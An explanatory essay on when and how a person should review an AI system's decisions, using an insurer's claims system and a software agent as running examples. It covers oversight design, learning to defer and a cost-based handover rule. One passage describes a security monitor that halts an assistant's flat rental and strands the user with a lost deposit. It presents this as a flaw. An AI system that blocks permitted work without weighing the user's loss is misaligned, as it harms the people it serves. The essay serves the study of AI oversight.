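# Where a human should stand between an AI system's uncertainty and its consequences

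## Uncertainty, consequence and the person between them

Human review of automated decisions means having a person check a computer system's proposed action before it happens. Organisations do this because automated systems are regularly ready to act while something about the case is still unclear. A fact may be missing, a rule may have two readings, or a request may leave out what the user wanted. *Unresolved uncertainty* is the doubt that remains when the system is ready to act. The *reviewer* is the person who can approve, change or stop the proposed action.

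An insurer's claims system might receive 10,000 claims a day. It can pay a claim, refuse it, or leave the decision to a staff reviewer, which is called a *handover*. If the system hands over 300 claims, reviewers see 3 percent of the day's claims, and the other 9,700 claimants get an answer that no person has looked at. The system may wrongly pay a claim, which costs the insurer money, or wrongly refuse one, which may leave someone living under a leaking roof.

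A software agent raises the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by issuing commands to other software. Suppose a user types "clear the old logs off the server", meaning the server's records of its own activity. The agent finds a directory, writes a command that would delete 4,000 files, and pauses. A prompt shows the user the command and two buttons, allow and deny. Because the reviewer also gave the order, some doubts are much easier to settle here than at the insurer.

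### Three kinds of doubt

A system may attach a confidence of 60 percent to its answer. The figure doesn't show what would raise that confidence, which depends on the source of the doubt.

Some uncertainty comes from chance in the world. The claims system may have to offer a lump sum to a man with an injured back, and the right sum depends on whether he will be working again in a year, which nobody can know in advance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on large AI models, gives the example of a fair coin toss, where no further context or training data would improve on a 50 percent forecast of heads. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, after the Latin word for dice.

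Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from the system's own lack of knowledge. Suppose a pipe burst in the week a policy began, and the file does not show whether the cover or the leak started first. The plumber's invoice would show it. Or suppose the file is complete, but the system was trained on few claims of that type, so its estimate is poor where an experienced claims handler's would be good.

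An agent can also be unsure what people want. "Old" logs might be those from before last week or those from a software version nobody runs any more, and even a perfect inventory of the server would not resolve the doubt. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that doubt about the task itself is "neither strictly aleatoric nor epistemic". Before a chatbot asks its follow-up question, it has no information that can reduce the doubt, but one reply from the user can.

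*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) measures uncertainty as the expected loss of a prediction and splits that loss into three parts that sum to the total. *Specification uncertainty* is the part that would disappear, on average, if the user's full intent were known. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that a better predictor would remove using the same input. The rest is due to chance, and a system can avoid it only by making no prediction.

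A small calculation shows why the split is useful. Suppose one system forecasts a coin toss, while another has an instruction with two equally likely readings, where deleting the files is certainly right on one reading and certainly wrong on the other. Neither system can do better than 50 percent, and both face one bit of uncertainty. The user can remove all the uncertainty about the instruction by saying which reading they meant, but nobody's answer can reduce the uncertainty about the coin.

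The components of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Vashurin and colleagues measured how often a score ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one, using 1,971 questions, 1,141 of them ambiguous. Total uncertainty achieved about 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it is nearly useless as a signal that somebody should ask the user for clarification. The specification component achieved 0.60 to 0.67 across three model set-ups, which means it misranked at least a third of the pairs. It did better, at 0.77 to 0.79, on a set that pairs intact questions with damaged versions of them. Two of the three set-ups used small models from Google's Gemma family, and larger models may do better.

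Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tries a simpler separation for agents. An agent asked to "find me a shirt" may report low confidence because the shop has hundreds of similar shirts, or because the user didn't specify a colour or size. It should search more carefully in the first case and ask the user a question in the second. Matsnev therefore has the model rate its confidence in the next action at every step and, separately, how incomplete the request looks. Once the incompleteness rating reaches a set threshold, the software replaces the action with a request for clarification. Matsnev tested this in a simulated household where half the tasks were deliberately vague, and scored each method on both missed and needless questions. Averaged over five models, the score was 73 percent higher than with a single confidence rating. Both ratings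 are still self-reported, and Matsnev lists overconfidence among the known weaknesses of such methods.

A reviewer cannot resolve uncertainty that comes from chance. She can decide whether the insurer should bear the risk of the injured back, but she cannot find out how the back will heal. She can resolve uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge if she has something the system lacked, such as the invoice, a telephone, or twenty years' experience of looking at burst pipes. A reviewer who sees the same file and has no special expertise is in no better position than the system was.

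When an AI system is unsure what someone wants, that person can settle the question. The agent's user can explain "old" in four words. The insurer's reviewer doesn't know whether a claimant would rather have her car repaired or written off, and has to ask her. But the reviewer may be able to say immediately whether the insurer meant "storm damage" to include a rotten tree that fell in a moderate wind, provided her job gives her the authority to speak for the company.

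### Where the person stands

An AI system's uncertainty can cause harm once something acts on its output, but most actions can still be cancelled for a time. The *commit point* is the moment after which nobody can cancel the action, only repair or compensate for it. For a claim payment, this is roughly when the bank transfer goes through. After that, the insurer can no longer withdraw the instruction and has to ask for its money back. Refusing a claim also has a commit point, though it is harder to see. If the claimant sells the damaged car for scrap after the refusal, winning an appeal will not bring it back.

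The agent's delete command passes its commit point within about a second, unless somebody keeps a backup, which delays the commit point until the day the backup expires. Designers can therefore partly control when it occurs. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, note that a coding agent's failed changes can often be reverted because version control keeps the earlier code.

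An *approval gate* holds an action until a reviewer allows it. The prompt with two buttons is one example, and the queue where handed-over claims wait is another. In an agent, the gate is part of what Zhu and Cai call the harness, the software around the language model that controls which actions are available and how they run. The harness can therefore enforce a rule such as "no deletion without approval" whatever command the model produces.

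Three common phrases describe where the person stands. A human *in the loop* approves an action before it takes effect. A human *on the loop* watches the system act and can interrupt it. When the human is *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene before the action takes effect, although somebody may audit the result later. The practical difference between the first two is that the action waits if a reviewer in the loop does nothing, but goes ahead if a reviewer on the loop does nothing.

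One system can contain all of these. At the insurer, reviewers are in the loop for the 300 claims in the queue. A supervisor who watches the running total of payments and can halt the batch is on the loop for the other 9,700, but only while the transfers are pending. If she sees the total an hour after the bank has moved the money, she is out of the loop for those claims, even if her job description says she oversees them.

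### Resolve, stop or pass through

A gate ensures that a person acts before the commit point, but it doesn't determine how that act affects the uncertainty. Much of the case for human review depends on that effect.

In the burst pipe example, the system has prepared a payment but has no date for the leak, and it refers the claim to a reviewer. She can *resolve* the doubt by ringing the plumber, and approve the payment once she learns that the leak began two days after the cover did. She can also *stop* the action by refusing or holding the payment. The doubt then remains but the insurer doesn't act on it, though the claimant is left waiting with a wet floor. Or she can read a neat summary, see nothing to object to, and click approve. In that case the doubt has *passed through* the review, because the insurer pays on exactly the evidence the system already had and the only addition to the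 file is her name.

An approval log doesn't show how carefully the person reviewed the decision. The entry reads "Approved, 14:32" whether they spent ten minutes on the phone with a plumber or glanced at the screen for three seconds. An insurer that counts approvals as evidence of careful review is therefore counting the glances too.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, describes a similar case in software development. A coding agent finds a flaw, writes a patch, updates the tests and submits the change to a human reviewer. The tests pass, but the reviewer must still judge whether they test anything beyond the agent's own assumptions, whether the agent's explanation matches the code, and who accepts the remaining uncertainty. A reviewer who approves the change because the tests passed accepts whatever the tests do not cover without checking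 it. Dykstra argues that a human in the loop makes a system accountable only if that person has the evidence, time and authority to intervene. The argument is conceptual and the paper offers no measurements, but it is hard to see what a reviewer could do without evidence, time and authority.

A reviewer needs information the system lacked or did not use to resolve a doubt, and the power to refuse before the commit point to stop an action. A reviewer with neither can only approve. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. Zhu and Cai add that an approval prompt can be too technical to understand or can arrive after the meaningful decision. In such cases, even a conscientious reviewer will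 almost certainly approve the action without a real check.

It is sometimes right to approve a decision without resolving the doubt behind it. The back injury claim has to be settled on the odds because no better information exists, and a senior handler who knows the odds and has authority to commit the insurer's money does nothing wrong by signing. Her signature matters because she knew what was still uncertain and could have refused.

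### Where the ideas come from

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to decide comes from character recognition. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) dealt with machines that had to read characters spoiled by poor printing or equipment noise. Chow weighed the consequences of the machine's decisions in advance and allowed it to reject a character it could not read well enough. VisionBib's bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then set out the best rule for rejecting and the tradeoff between errors and rejections. A rejected case may go to another system or to a human supervisor, but the theory did not cover what the supervisor would do with it.

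In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the unreliable human operator still leaves that operator the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator has to watch for rare faults, although people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails, using skills that have faded through disuse when the plant requires more skill than usual. And if the computer is there because its judgement is better than the operator's, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from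 three fields to trace where the ironies persist.

A claims reviewer with 300 flagged files has plenty to look at, so she has less trouble staying attentive than the supervisor watching the payment totals. The rest of the argument fits her well, because she gets the files the designers could not get the system to decide, and she gets less practice on ordinary claims with every year that the system handles them.

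## What the human check is meant to guarantee

An insurer that puts a reviewer between its claims system and its customers may want her to catch mistakes or to give an approval that only a person is allowed to give. It may also want her to answer for the decision, to consider each claimant as an individual, or to be able to switch the system off. Each of these aims requires the reviewer to be at a particular point in the process, and each needs its own test. The aims are easy to confuse because one person seems to serve them all.

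### Five guarantees

A reviewer can only catch errors in the cases she sees. Suppose the system is wrong on 60 of the 300 claims it hands over and on 97 of the 9,700 it decides alone. A reviewer who never makes a mistake will correct 60 of the 157 errors, or 38 percent. To catch the rest, someone has to review claims the system was confident about, and has to do it before the commit point unless the insurer can repair the damage later. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The insurer could test this by planting claims with known answers throughout the day's work and counting the wrong decisions that still go out. Counting how often reviewers overturn the system would not test this, because some of the overturned decisions may have been right.

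Some acts need a person's authority whether or not a machine would get them right. The insurer's rules might allow only a licensed handler to refuse a claim, in which case she must approve each refusal at the approval gate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates a recommendation from a decision and a decision from its execution, and it places control over what an agent may do at the moment it acts. To test the guarantee, the insurer can try to send a refusal without the handler's approval, or to alter the letter after she has approved it. The software agent needs the same test, and it fails if it can delete a directory other than the one the user approved. A system could pass these tests even if the person approving had poor judgement.

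Fixing responsibility means ensuring that someone can fairly be asked to answer for a decision. That person may be far removed from the individual claim, like the director who decided which sums the system may pay on its own. The insurer can test this by taking a decision that went wrong and looking for someone who understood at the time what the system might do and could have changed it. A name in the approval log doesn't show that such a person existed. Whether a court would blame that person is a separate question.

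Individual consideration requires someone to read the claimant's file, and preferably be able to talk to her, either before the decision or on an appeal early enough to help. For example, she might have reported a leak late because she was in hospital, when the claim form has no box for that. A fact like this must be able to change the result once she mentions it.

The power to stop the system applies to the whole stream of decisions. A supervisor on the loop can have this power without reviewing individual files, provided she can tell in time that something is wrong. An insurer can test it with a drill in which she presses the stop button on an ordinary working day and someone counts the payments that still leave the bank. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this kind of real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor the system's aggregate behaviour and may retrain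 or redesign it. Developers may notice a rise in refusals in one region that no single file would reveal, but retraining the model later would not stop the payments being made now.

The table compares three arrangements the insurer might choose.

| Guarantee | Reviewers decide the 300 doubtful claims | A licensed handler signs the day's refusals as one list | A supervisor watches payment totals and can halt them |
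|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Only among the 300 | Hardly any | Only errors large enough to show in the totals |
| Authorising refusals | Only among the 300 | Yes | No |
| Fixing responsibility | For the 300, if reviewers have the facts and can refuse | Doubtful, since she does not know what is in the files | Only for failing to halt the batch |
| Individual consideration | For 300 claimants | No | No |
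| Stopping the system | No | Refusals only | Payments only, while transfers are pending |

Suppose the handler's list has 600 refusals on it, and no letter goes out until she signs. The insurer has kept its rule that only a licensed handler may refuse a claim. But the handler hasn't read the 600 files, so she will miss nearly every error in them, and the claimant who was in hospital will get the same letter the machine would have sent on its own.

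### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask when a person overseeing an AI system reduces risk. They acknowledge that oversight can have other aims, including accuracy, human autonomy and accountability, but they define effectiveness in terms of risk reduction. They consider a person effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

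The human overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. If her stop button doesn't work, or nobody at her workplace acts on her objections, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. A button that halts an entire production line is still a real option, even if it is an unattractive one.

*Epistemic access* means that the reviewer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. She doesn't need perfect knowledge. For the burst pipe claim, she needs to know the date on the plumber's invoice, but not how the model weighs dates.

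A person has *self-control* if she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Someone badly short of sleep may lack it. So may someone whose job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Sterz and colleagues' example of such a job is overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles.

Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*: she must want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could meet the first three conditions and use them to do harm. Ordinary conflicts of interest matter too. A recruiter's duty to keep the process fair may conflict with her duty to invite only the best candidates, and a claims reviewer may have a similar conflict if her bonus depends on how many files she closes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops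 and the psychology of work, suggests that more satisfying jobs could make fitting intentions more likely, though designers cannot rule out bad intentions.

Sterz and colleagues adopt a definition of moral responsibility with the same three parts, causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and sum up the result as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". This links two of the five guarantees. If the insurer withholds the plumber's invoice from its reviewer, she can't catch the error, and the insurer can't fairly hold her morally responsible for missing it. A malicious reviewer who has the invoice, the time and the power to refuse is fully responsible for what she lets through, but she doesn't protect anyone because she lacks fitting intentions.

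The definition's weak point is the word "enough". Sterz and colleagues say that a person knows enough if she has the knowledge she needs to achieve her objectives, but they leave open how effective she must be in a given setting. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying what a failed reviewer lacked than for predicting whether a new one will succeed. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test the conditions on reviewers.

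### Control over the whole system

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted humans to remain in control of lethal force, and responsible for it, but had no detailed account of what that control would consist of. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to supply one. It starts from a philosophical theory that people are responsible for an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper then treats the machine as part of the process through which people act, and derives two conditions for the whole system, including the people who design and use it.

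The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. This applies to situations that haven't happened as well as those that have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did it by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

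A claims system could go wrong in the same way. If most of the fraud in its training data came from one postcode, it might refuse claims because of the postcode. It would stop a good deal of fraud, and its count of correct decisions might look excellent, but it would also refuse the honest claimants who live there. To find the fault, the insurer would have to change only the postcode on a claim and see whether the decision changes.

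The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same can easily happen at an insurer, where the data scientists know that the model performs poorly on burst-pipe claims but expect the claims department to deal with it, and the claims director takes full responsibility for a model she believes to be reliable. The data scientists understand the model and the director accepts responsibility for it, but tracing requires one person to do both. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022)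 describes the purpose of such control as avoiding responsibility gaps, where no moral agent is responsible.

On this account, the person in control doesn't have to be close to the decision in time or space. A director who understands the model, sets its limits and accepts responsibility for the results might give the insurer meaningful human control over claims that no reviewer opens. Control also doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has control over it, and an insurer that deliberately built a system to refuse valid claims would have control over that system. The tracking condition refers to the "relevant" reasons, but people can disagree about whose reasons those are, and the definition doesn't specify whether they are those of the insurer's shareholders or its claimants.

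### A reviewer with two buttons

Many reviewers can only approve or reject what the system proposes. This gives a reviewer real but narrow causal power, because she can block a payment of £4,000 but cannot change it to £6,000. Her reject button is a pseudo-option if the system keeps proposing the same payment until somebody approves it.

Her epistemic access depends on what the screen shows and whether she can look beyond it. Her self-control depends partly on the workload. A person who handles all 300 claims alone in an eight-hour day, without a break, has 96 seconds for each. Her intentions can also suffer. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let an output stand if they think they cannot explain the override well.

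The buttons improve tracking only if the reviewer sometimes presses a different one when the relevant facts differ. The insurer could test this by showing her pairs of files that differ in one important respect, such as whether the leak began before the cover started. If she approves both, she and the system together respond to reasons no better than the system did alone.

Tracing is harder for her to satisfy. She probably knows people will blame her for a bad decision, but she may not know where the model is unreliable. Unless she learns that, the insurer needs someone further up who knows it and accepts responsibility.

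*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. Feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires a person who recognises that the system's effects are theirs to answer for, and an overseer with no real choice seems less likely to recognise this.

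### Three ways to put a person in the computation

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to describe how much a person can affect a result. It models the automated part as a program that can pause to consult an *oracle*, the theory's name for an outside source whose answers the program takes as given. The human reviewer is the oracle. The term implies only that the program's developers can't compute her answers themselves, not that her answers are right or even consistent.

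A question counts as a *real query* if different answers leave different sets of possible outputs, not counting the option of stopping the program with no output. Chiodo and colleagues then distinguish three arrangements. Here *x* is the claim, *m* is what the program does with it, and *f* is the reviewer's answer to whatever she receives.

- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The output is *m(x)*, or nothing if she stops it. The program computes what mathematicians call a total function, which doesn't depend on her.
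- In an *endpoint action* there is one real query, at the end, and her answer is the output: *f(m(x))*. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, which turns a whole problem into a single question for the oracle.
- In an *involved interaction* there are several real queries, with no limit fixed in advance. Her first answer *a₁* helps determine the next question, so that *a₂ = f(m(x, a₁))*, and so on. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, where the program can keep consulting the oracle as it works.

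A route planner can take any of these forms. It may offer the driver one route to accept or ignore, or several to choose from. It may also start from a goal, such as "I want to visit my sibling", collect details about when the person is travelling, with whom and what they are carrying, and then recommend the train instead of driving.

The same two-button screen could put the reviewer in different categories, depending on what "reject" does. If it only holds the payment, she is doing trivial monitoring. If it sends the claimant a refusal, she is choosing between two outcomes, which counts as an endpoint action.

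Trivial monitoring lets a person prevent a bad output, which Chiodo and colleagues accept can be a crucial safety role. But she can't replace the output with a better one or see how the program reached it. Because she is mostly passive, they think she is especially prone to fatigue, to lacking the courage or perceived authority to halt the process, and to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. This arrangement can also hide that she never had enough power to intervene.

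Chiodo and colleagues give the example of the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, in March 2018. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before the collision, but it did not warn the employee, who had been looking down, until 0.2 seconds before impact. Chiodo and colleagues classify the employee's role as trivial monitoring, which is debatable because a driver who takes the wheel can steer as well as stop. The failures they list apply either way: an unrealistic demand for constant attention, a late warning and almost no time to react.

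An endpoint action lets the person choose the outcome using knowledge or values the program lacks. But she can only work with what the program gives her, and she can't correct its earlier mistakes. Everything depends on this one decision, which Chiodo and colleagues say can fail if the outputs are incomplete or she can't understand them, if the interface is badly designed, if she is notified late or has too little time, or if her judgement is biased and nobody else checks it.

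Answering questions throughout the program's work gives the user the most influence. She can correct the program along the way, and each question shows her something about what it is doing. This can also make large choices manageable. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. A program could in principle list them all in one final question, but nobody could choose sensibly from a list that long. The risks are unclear roles, tiredness, biases that build up from one answer to the next, and a program that adapts to its user in ways nobody intended. A long exchange may also look like close supervision while having little effect on the result.

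Chiodo and colleagues generally favour involved interaction for safety, but they note that more frequent handoffs between person and program make it easier to see what went into a decision and harder to say whose contribution made it go wrong. An insurer might therefore be more likely to catch errors but find it harder to assign responsibility for them. Other guarantees need much less interaction. Trivial monitoring is enough for a supervisor whose only job is to halt the payments, or for a handler whose signature the rules require.

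The mathematics sets an upper limit on a person's influence but doesn't measure how well she uses it. Chiodo and colleagues developed the list of failures from ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, which they compared with existing research, but the list doesn't show how common each failure is. Even classifying a real system correctly can be difficult. It is easy to show that a program sends questions to a reviewer, but proving that her answers make a difference may require analyzing the whole program.

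### When the check catches little

Human review can be worth paying for even if reviewers miss many errors. A judge's signature on a search warrant, for example, matters because the law gives that decision to judges and because this judge could have refused. It would still matter if a computer were better at predicting what the police would find. Chiodo and colleagues allow for cases in which law or morality requires a person to respond to a question that a machine could have answered. In these cases, the person's contribution is moral rather than computational.

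Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report a stronger view from the debate over weapons, held by the Holy See among others, that it is wrong in principle for a machine, however advanced, to control whether a person lives or dies. On this view, a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do would still be unacceptable. The equivalent view at the insurer is that a woman with a leaking roof should get her answer from someone who can listen to her objection, understand what the roof means to her and change their mind. She might reasonably feel wronged by even a correct refusal if no person had considered it.

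The argument from dignity seems right to a degree, though it is much more persuasive about killing than about roof repairs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't rely on it. They hold that delegating a decision to a machine need not remove human responsibility, and they leave open the possibility that highly autonomous weapons could be under meaningful human control. Anyone who defends individual review on grounds of dignity therefore has to explain why a responsible director higher up isn't enough. The answer has to be that the claimant needs something from the person who decides her case, such as being heard, and a three-second click doesn't provide that. The argument from authority has a similar limit, because a handler who isn't free to refuse isn't really authorising anything.

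Neither argument is a reason to expect fewer wrong decisions. Reviewers can add errors, as Gaube and colleagues note, so a check that treats claimants with more respect could also wrongly refuse more of them. An insurer that keeps its reviewers for the sake of dignity or authority still has to show by other means that its decisions are safe, so cutting back on testing the system because a person signs every refusal would be a mistake.

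## When a system should hand a case to a person

An insurer that cannot review every claim has to choose which ones a person should see. A review helps only if the reviewer is more likely than the system to get that claim right. The system's uncertainty about a claim doesn't show whether she is, so the claims it is least sure about are not necessarily the best ones to send her.

### The handover rule

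Let *p* be the probability that the system's decision on a claim is wrong, and *h* the probability that the reviewer would get the same claim wrong. A wrong decision causes a loss *L*, and a review costs *c*. If the system decides alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If it hands the claim over, the insurer pays for the review and still bears the cost of the reviewer's mistakes, so the expected cost is *hL + c*. The handover is worthwhile when

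*(p − h)L > c*

Suppose a wrong decision costs 5,000 euros and a review costs 20 euros. On one claim, the system has a 4 percent chance of being wrong and the reviewer has a 1 percent chance. A review avoids an expected loss of 150 euros, so the system should hand the claim over. On a second claim, the system again has a 4 percent chance of being wrong, but the reviewer has the same sparse file and would be wrong 3.8 percent of the time. A review would then cost 20 euros to avoid an expected loss of only 10, so the system should decide alone.

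High uncertainty is therefore not enough to justify asking a person. In the case of the injured back, the system and the reviewer might each be wrong 40 percent of the time, so a review would gain nothing. Yet a claim the system is 98 percent sure of may be worth reviewing. If an experienced handler would be wrong about such a claim only once in 200 times, a review would save an expected 75 euros.

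The size of the claim matters too. To justify her 20 euros, the reviewer has to be only 0.4 percentage points better than the system on a 5,000-euro claim, but 10 points better on a 200-euro claim.

The insurer can easily get two of these numbers wrong. The probability *h* refers to the claim in hand, and a reviewer who errs on 1 percent of all claims may err on a much larger share of the difficult ones that reach her. The loss *L* has to include what the claimant loses. If it covers only the insurer's own money, a wrongful refusal looks like a saving. If wrongful refusals and wrongful payments do different amounts of harm, the insurer has to work out the expected loss for each.

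If the staff can review only 300 claims a day, the insurer can rank the claims by *(p − h)L* and hand over the top 300.

### Holding or refusing the case

The system can also wait. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of being wrong about the burst pipe, and the reviewer, with the same file, has a 29.5 percent chance. Deciding alone has an expected cost of 1,500 euros, and a review lowers that to 1,495. But the system could hold the payment for a week and ask the plumber for the invoice. If the delay costs 60 euros and the invoice cuts the chance of error to 1 percent, the expected total is 110 euros, without taking any of the reviewer's time.

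Waiting for information makes sense only if the information could change the decision. Chang (2026), in *TRW*, applies this test to simulated flood rescues, where a planner must choose between sending a boat through a channel now and taking a longer, safer route. A new reading of the water level takes resources, so it is worth getting if it might change which route is better, but not if the boat could get through at any plausible level, however uncertain the level is. Chang's system also treats holding, blocking and escalating an action as separate outcomes, so a plan that needs only a new reading doesn't have to be sent to a person.

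Refusing to act can harm the user even when it looks like the safe choice. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a user whose software assistant pays a holding deposit on a flat and then starts sending documents to the letting agency. The agency's own agent demands a complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit and gets a generic error message. Whoever set the monitor's rules had not accounted for what the user would lose if it stopped the process. A person could have argued with the agency or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

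### Chow's threshold and learning to defer

Chow's rule for rejecting unreadable characters is the handover rule for a person who never makes mistakes. If *h* is zero, the system should hand over whenever *p* exceeds *c/L*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for yes-or-no decisions, expressing the cost of rejecting a case as a fraction of the cost of an error. If that fraction is 0.2, the system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80 percent, answers no when it is below 20 percent, and rejects everything in between. Whether the probability is 88 or 96 percent doesn't matter, because the system answers yes either way.

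*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models that can escalate to a human. For the 5,000-euro claims, the threshold is 99.6 percent confidence. The system was 96 percent confident about both claims above, so it would hand over both. Accounting for the reviewer's errors changes the threshold to *1 − h − c/L*, which is 98.6 percent for the first claim and 95.8 percent for the second, so the system hands over only the first.

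In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training a system to account for the person's errors, which they called *learning to defer*. Earlier methods gave the system a fixed penalty during training each time it handed over a case. Madras and colleagues replaced this with the loss from the person's decision. The two methods are equivalent if the person does equally well on every case, but real people don't. In their example, a model that detects melanoma is poor at spotting the kind without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting it, the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty. If the doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases. The experiments used simulated decision-makers, so they provide little evidence of how well the method works with real reviewers.

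Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when all errors are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. This is the handover rule with *c* set to zero, and they note that a penalty for asking is easy to add.

One way to train such a system is to give the model an extra output, meaning "defer". On every past case, the training raises the probability of the correct answer. If the expert got that case right, it also raises the probability of "defer". The loss on a case is −log *q*(correct answer), plus −log *q*(defer) if the expert was right, where *q* is the probability the model gives to each output. The model can thus learn where the expert tends to be right, even if it never sees the information she relies on.

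A simpler approach is to train the model alone, estimate the expert's reliability separately, and give each case to whichever is more confident. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail. In their example, the expert is always right about the larger of two groups, and the model is too simple to fit both groups, so training it on everyone makes it fit neither well. It would be better to train the model mainly on the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. An insurer whose handlers are excellent on water damage might likewise want to focus a small model on car claims.

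*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes later research that extends the method to several experts with different costs, and to cases where the model is already fixed and only the deferral rule has to be learned. The latter would suit an insurer that bought its model from another company. Either way, training requires records of what reviewers decided on a representative sample of claims, which an insurer won't have if it has only shown them doubtful ones.

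### A robot that asks which bowl

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores, whatever their quality, into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* to build KnowNo, which decides when a robot should ask a person for instructions.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

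1. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, such as "put plastic bowl in microwave". The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score. Say the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35, and the rest less than 0.1 each.
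3. The software keeps every option that scores above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.2, both bowls stay in.
4. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Here there are two, so it asks the person to choose. If the right option isn't among them, the person stops the robot.

The cutoff comes from 400 earlier scenarios in which the researchers knew the right option. For each one, they subtract the right option's score from 1, so a higher result means the model did worse. To reach a target of 85 percent, they sort the 400 results and take the 341st smallest. If that is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.2. When a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its result is equally likely to land at any of the 401 places in the order. Its right option therefore has at least a 341 in 401 chance, or just over 85 percent, of scoring at or above the cutoff. In practice, Ren and colleagues calibrate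 a little more strictly, so that they can be 99 percent sure the target holds for the particular 400 scenarios they drew.

The guarantee does not require the model's confidence to be accurate. GPT-3.5 had a strong bias towards the last two letters, and it still met the target, but only by asking for help in 86 percent of scenarios, compared with 67 percent for Google's PaLM 2. It does depend on other assumptions:

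- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios.
- The person gives correct help whenever the robot asks.
- The text given to the model describes the relevant objects fully.
- The robot can physically carry out the step it chooses.

The last of these made a difference in a real office kitchen, where the plan was right in 87 percent of trials but the robot completed the task in only 76 percent. The guarantee is also an average over scenarios, so a robot could meet an 85 percent target and still fail nearly every time on some rare kind of request.

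KnowNo has no term for the reviewer's error rate, so it treats the reviewer's answer as correct. That is reasonable for the bowl, because the person who gave the order knows which one they meant, but it would be a poor assumption for the injured back.

### How well language models judge themselves

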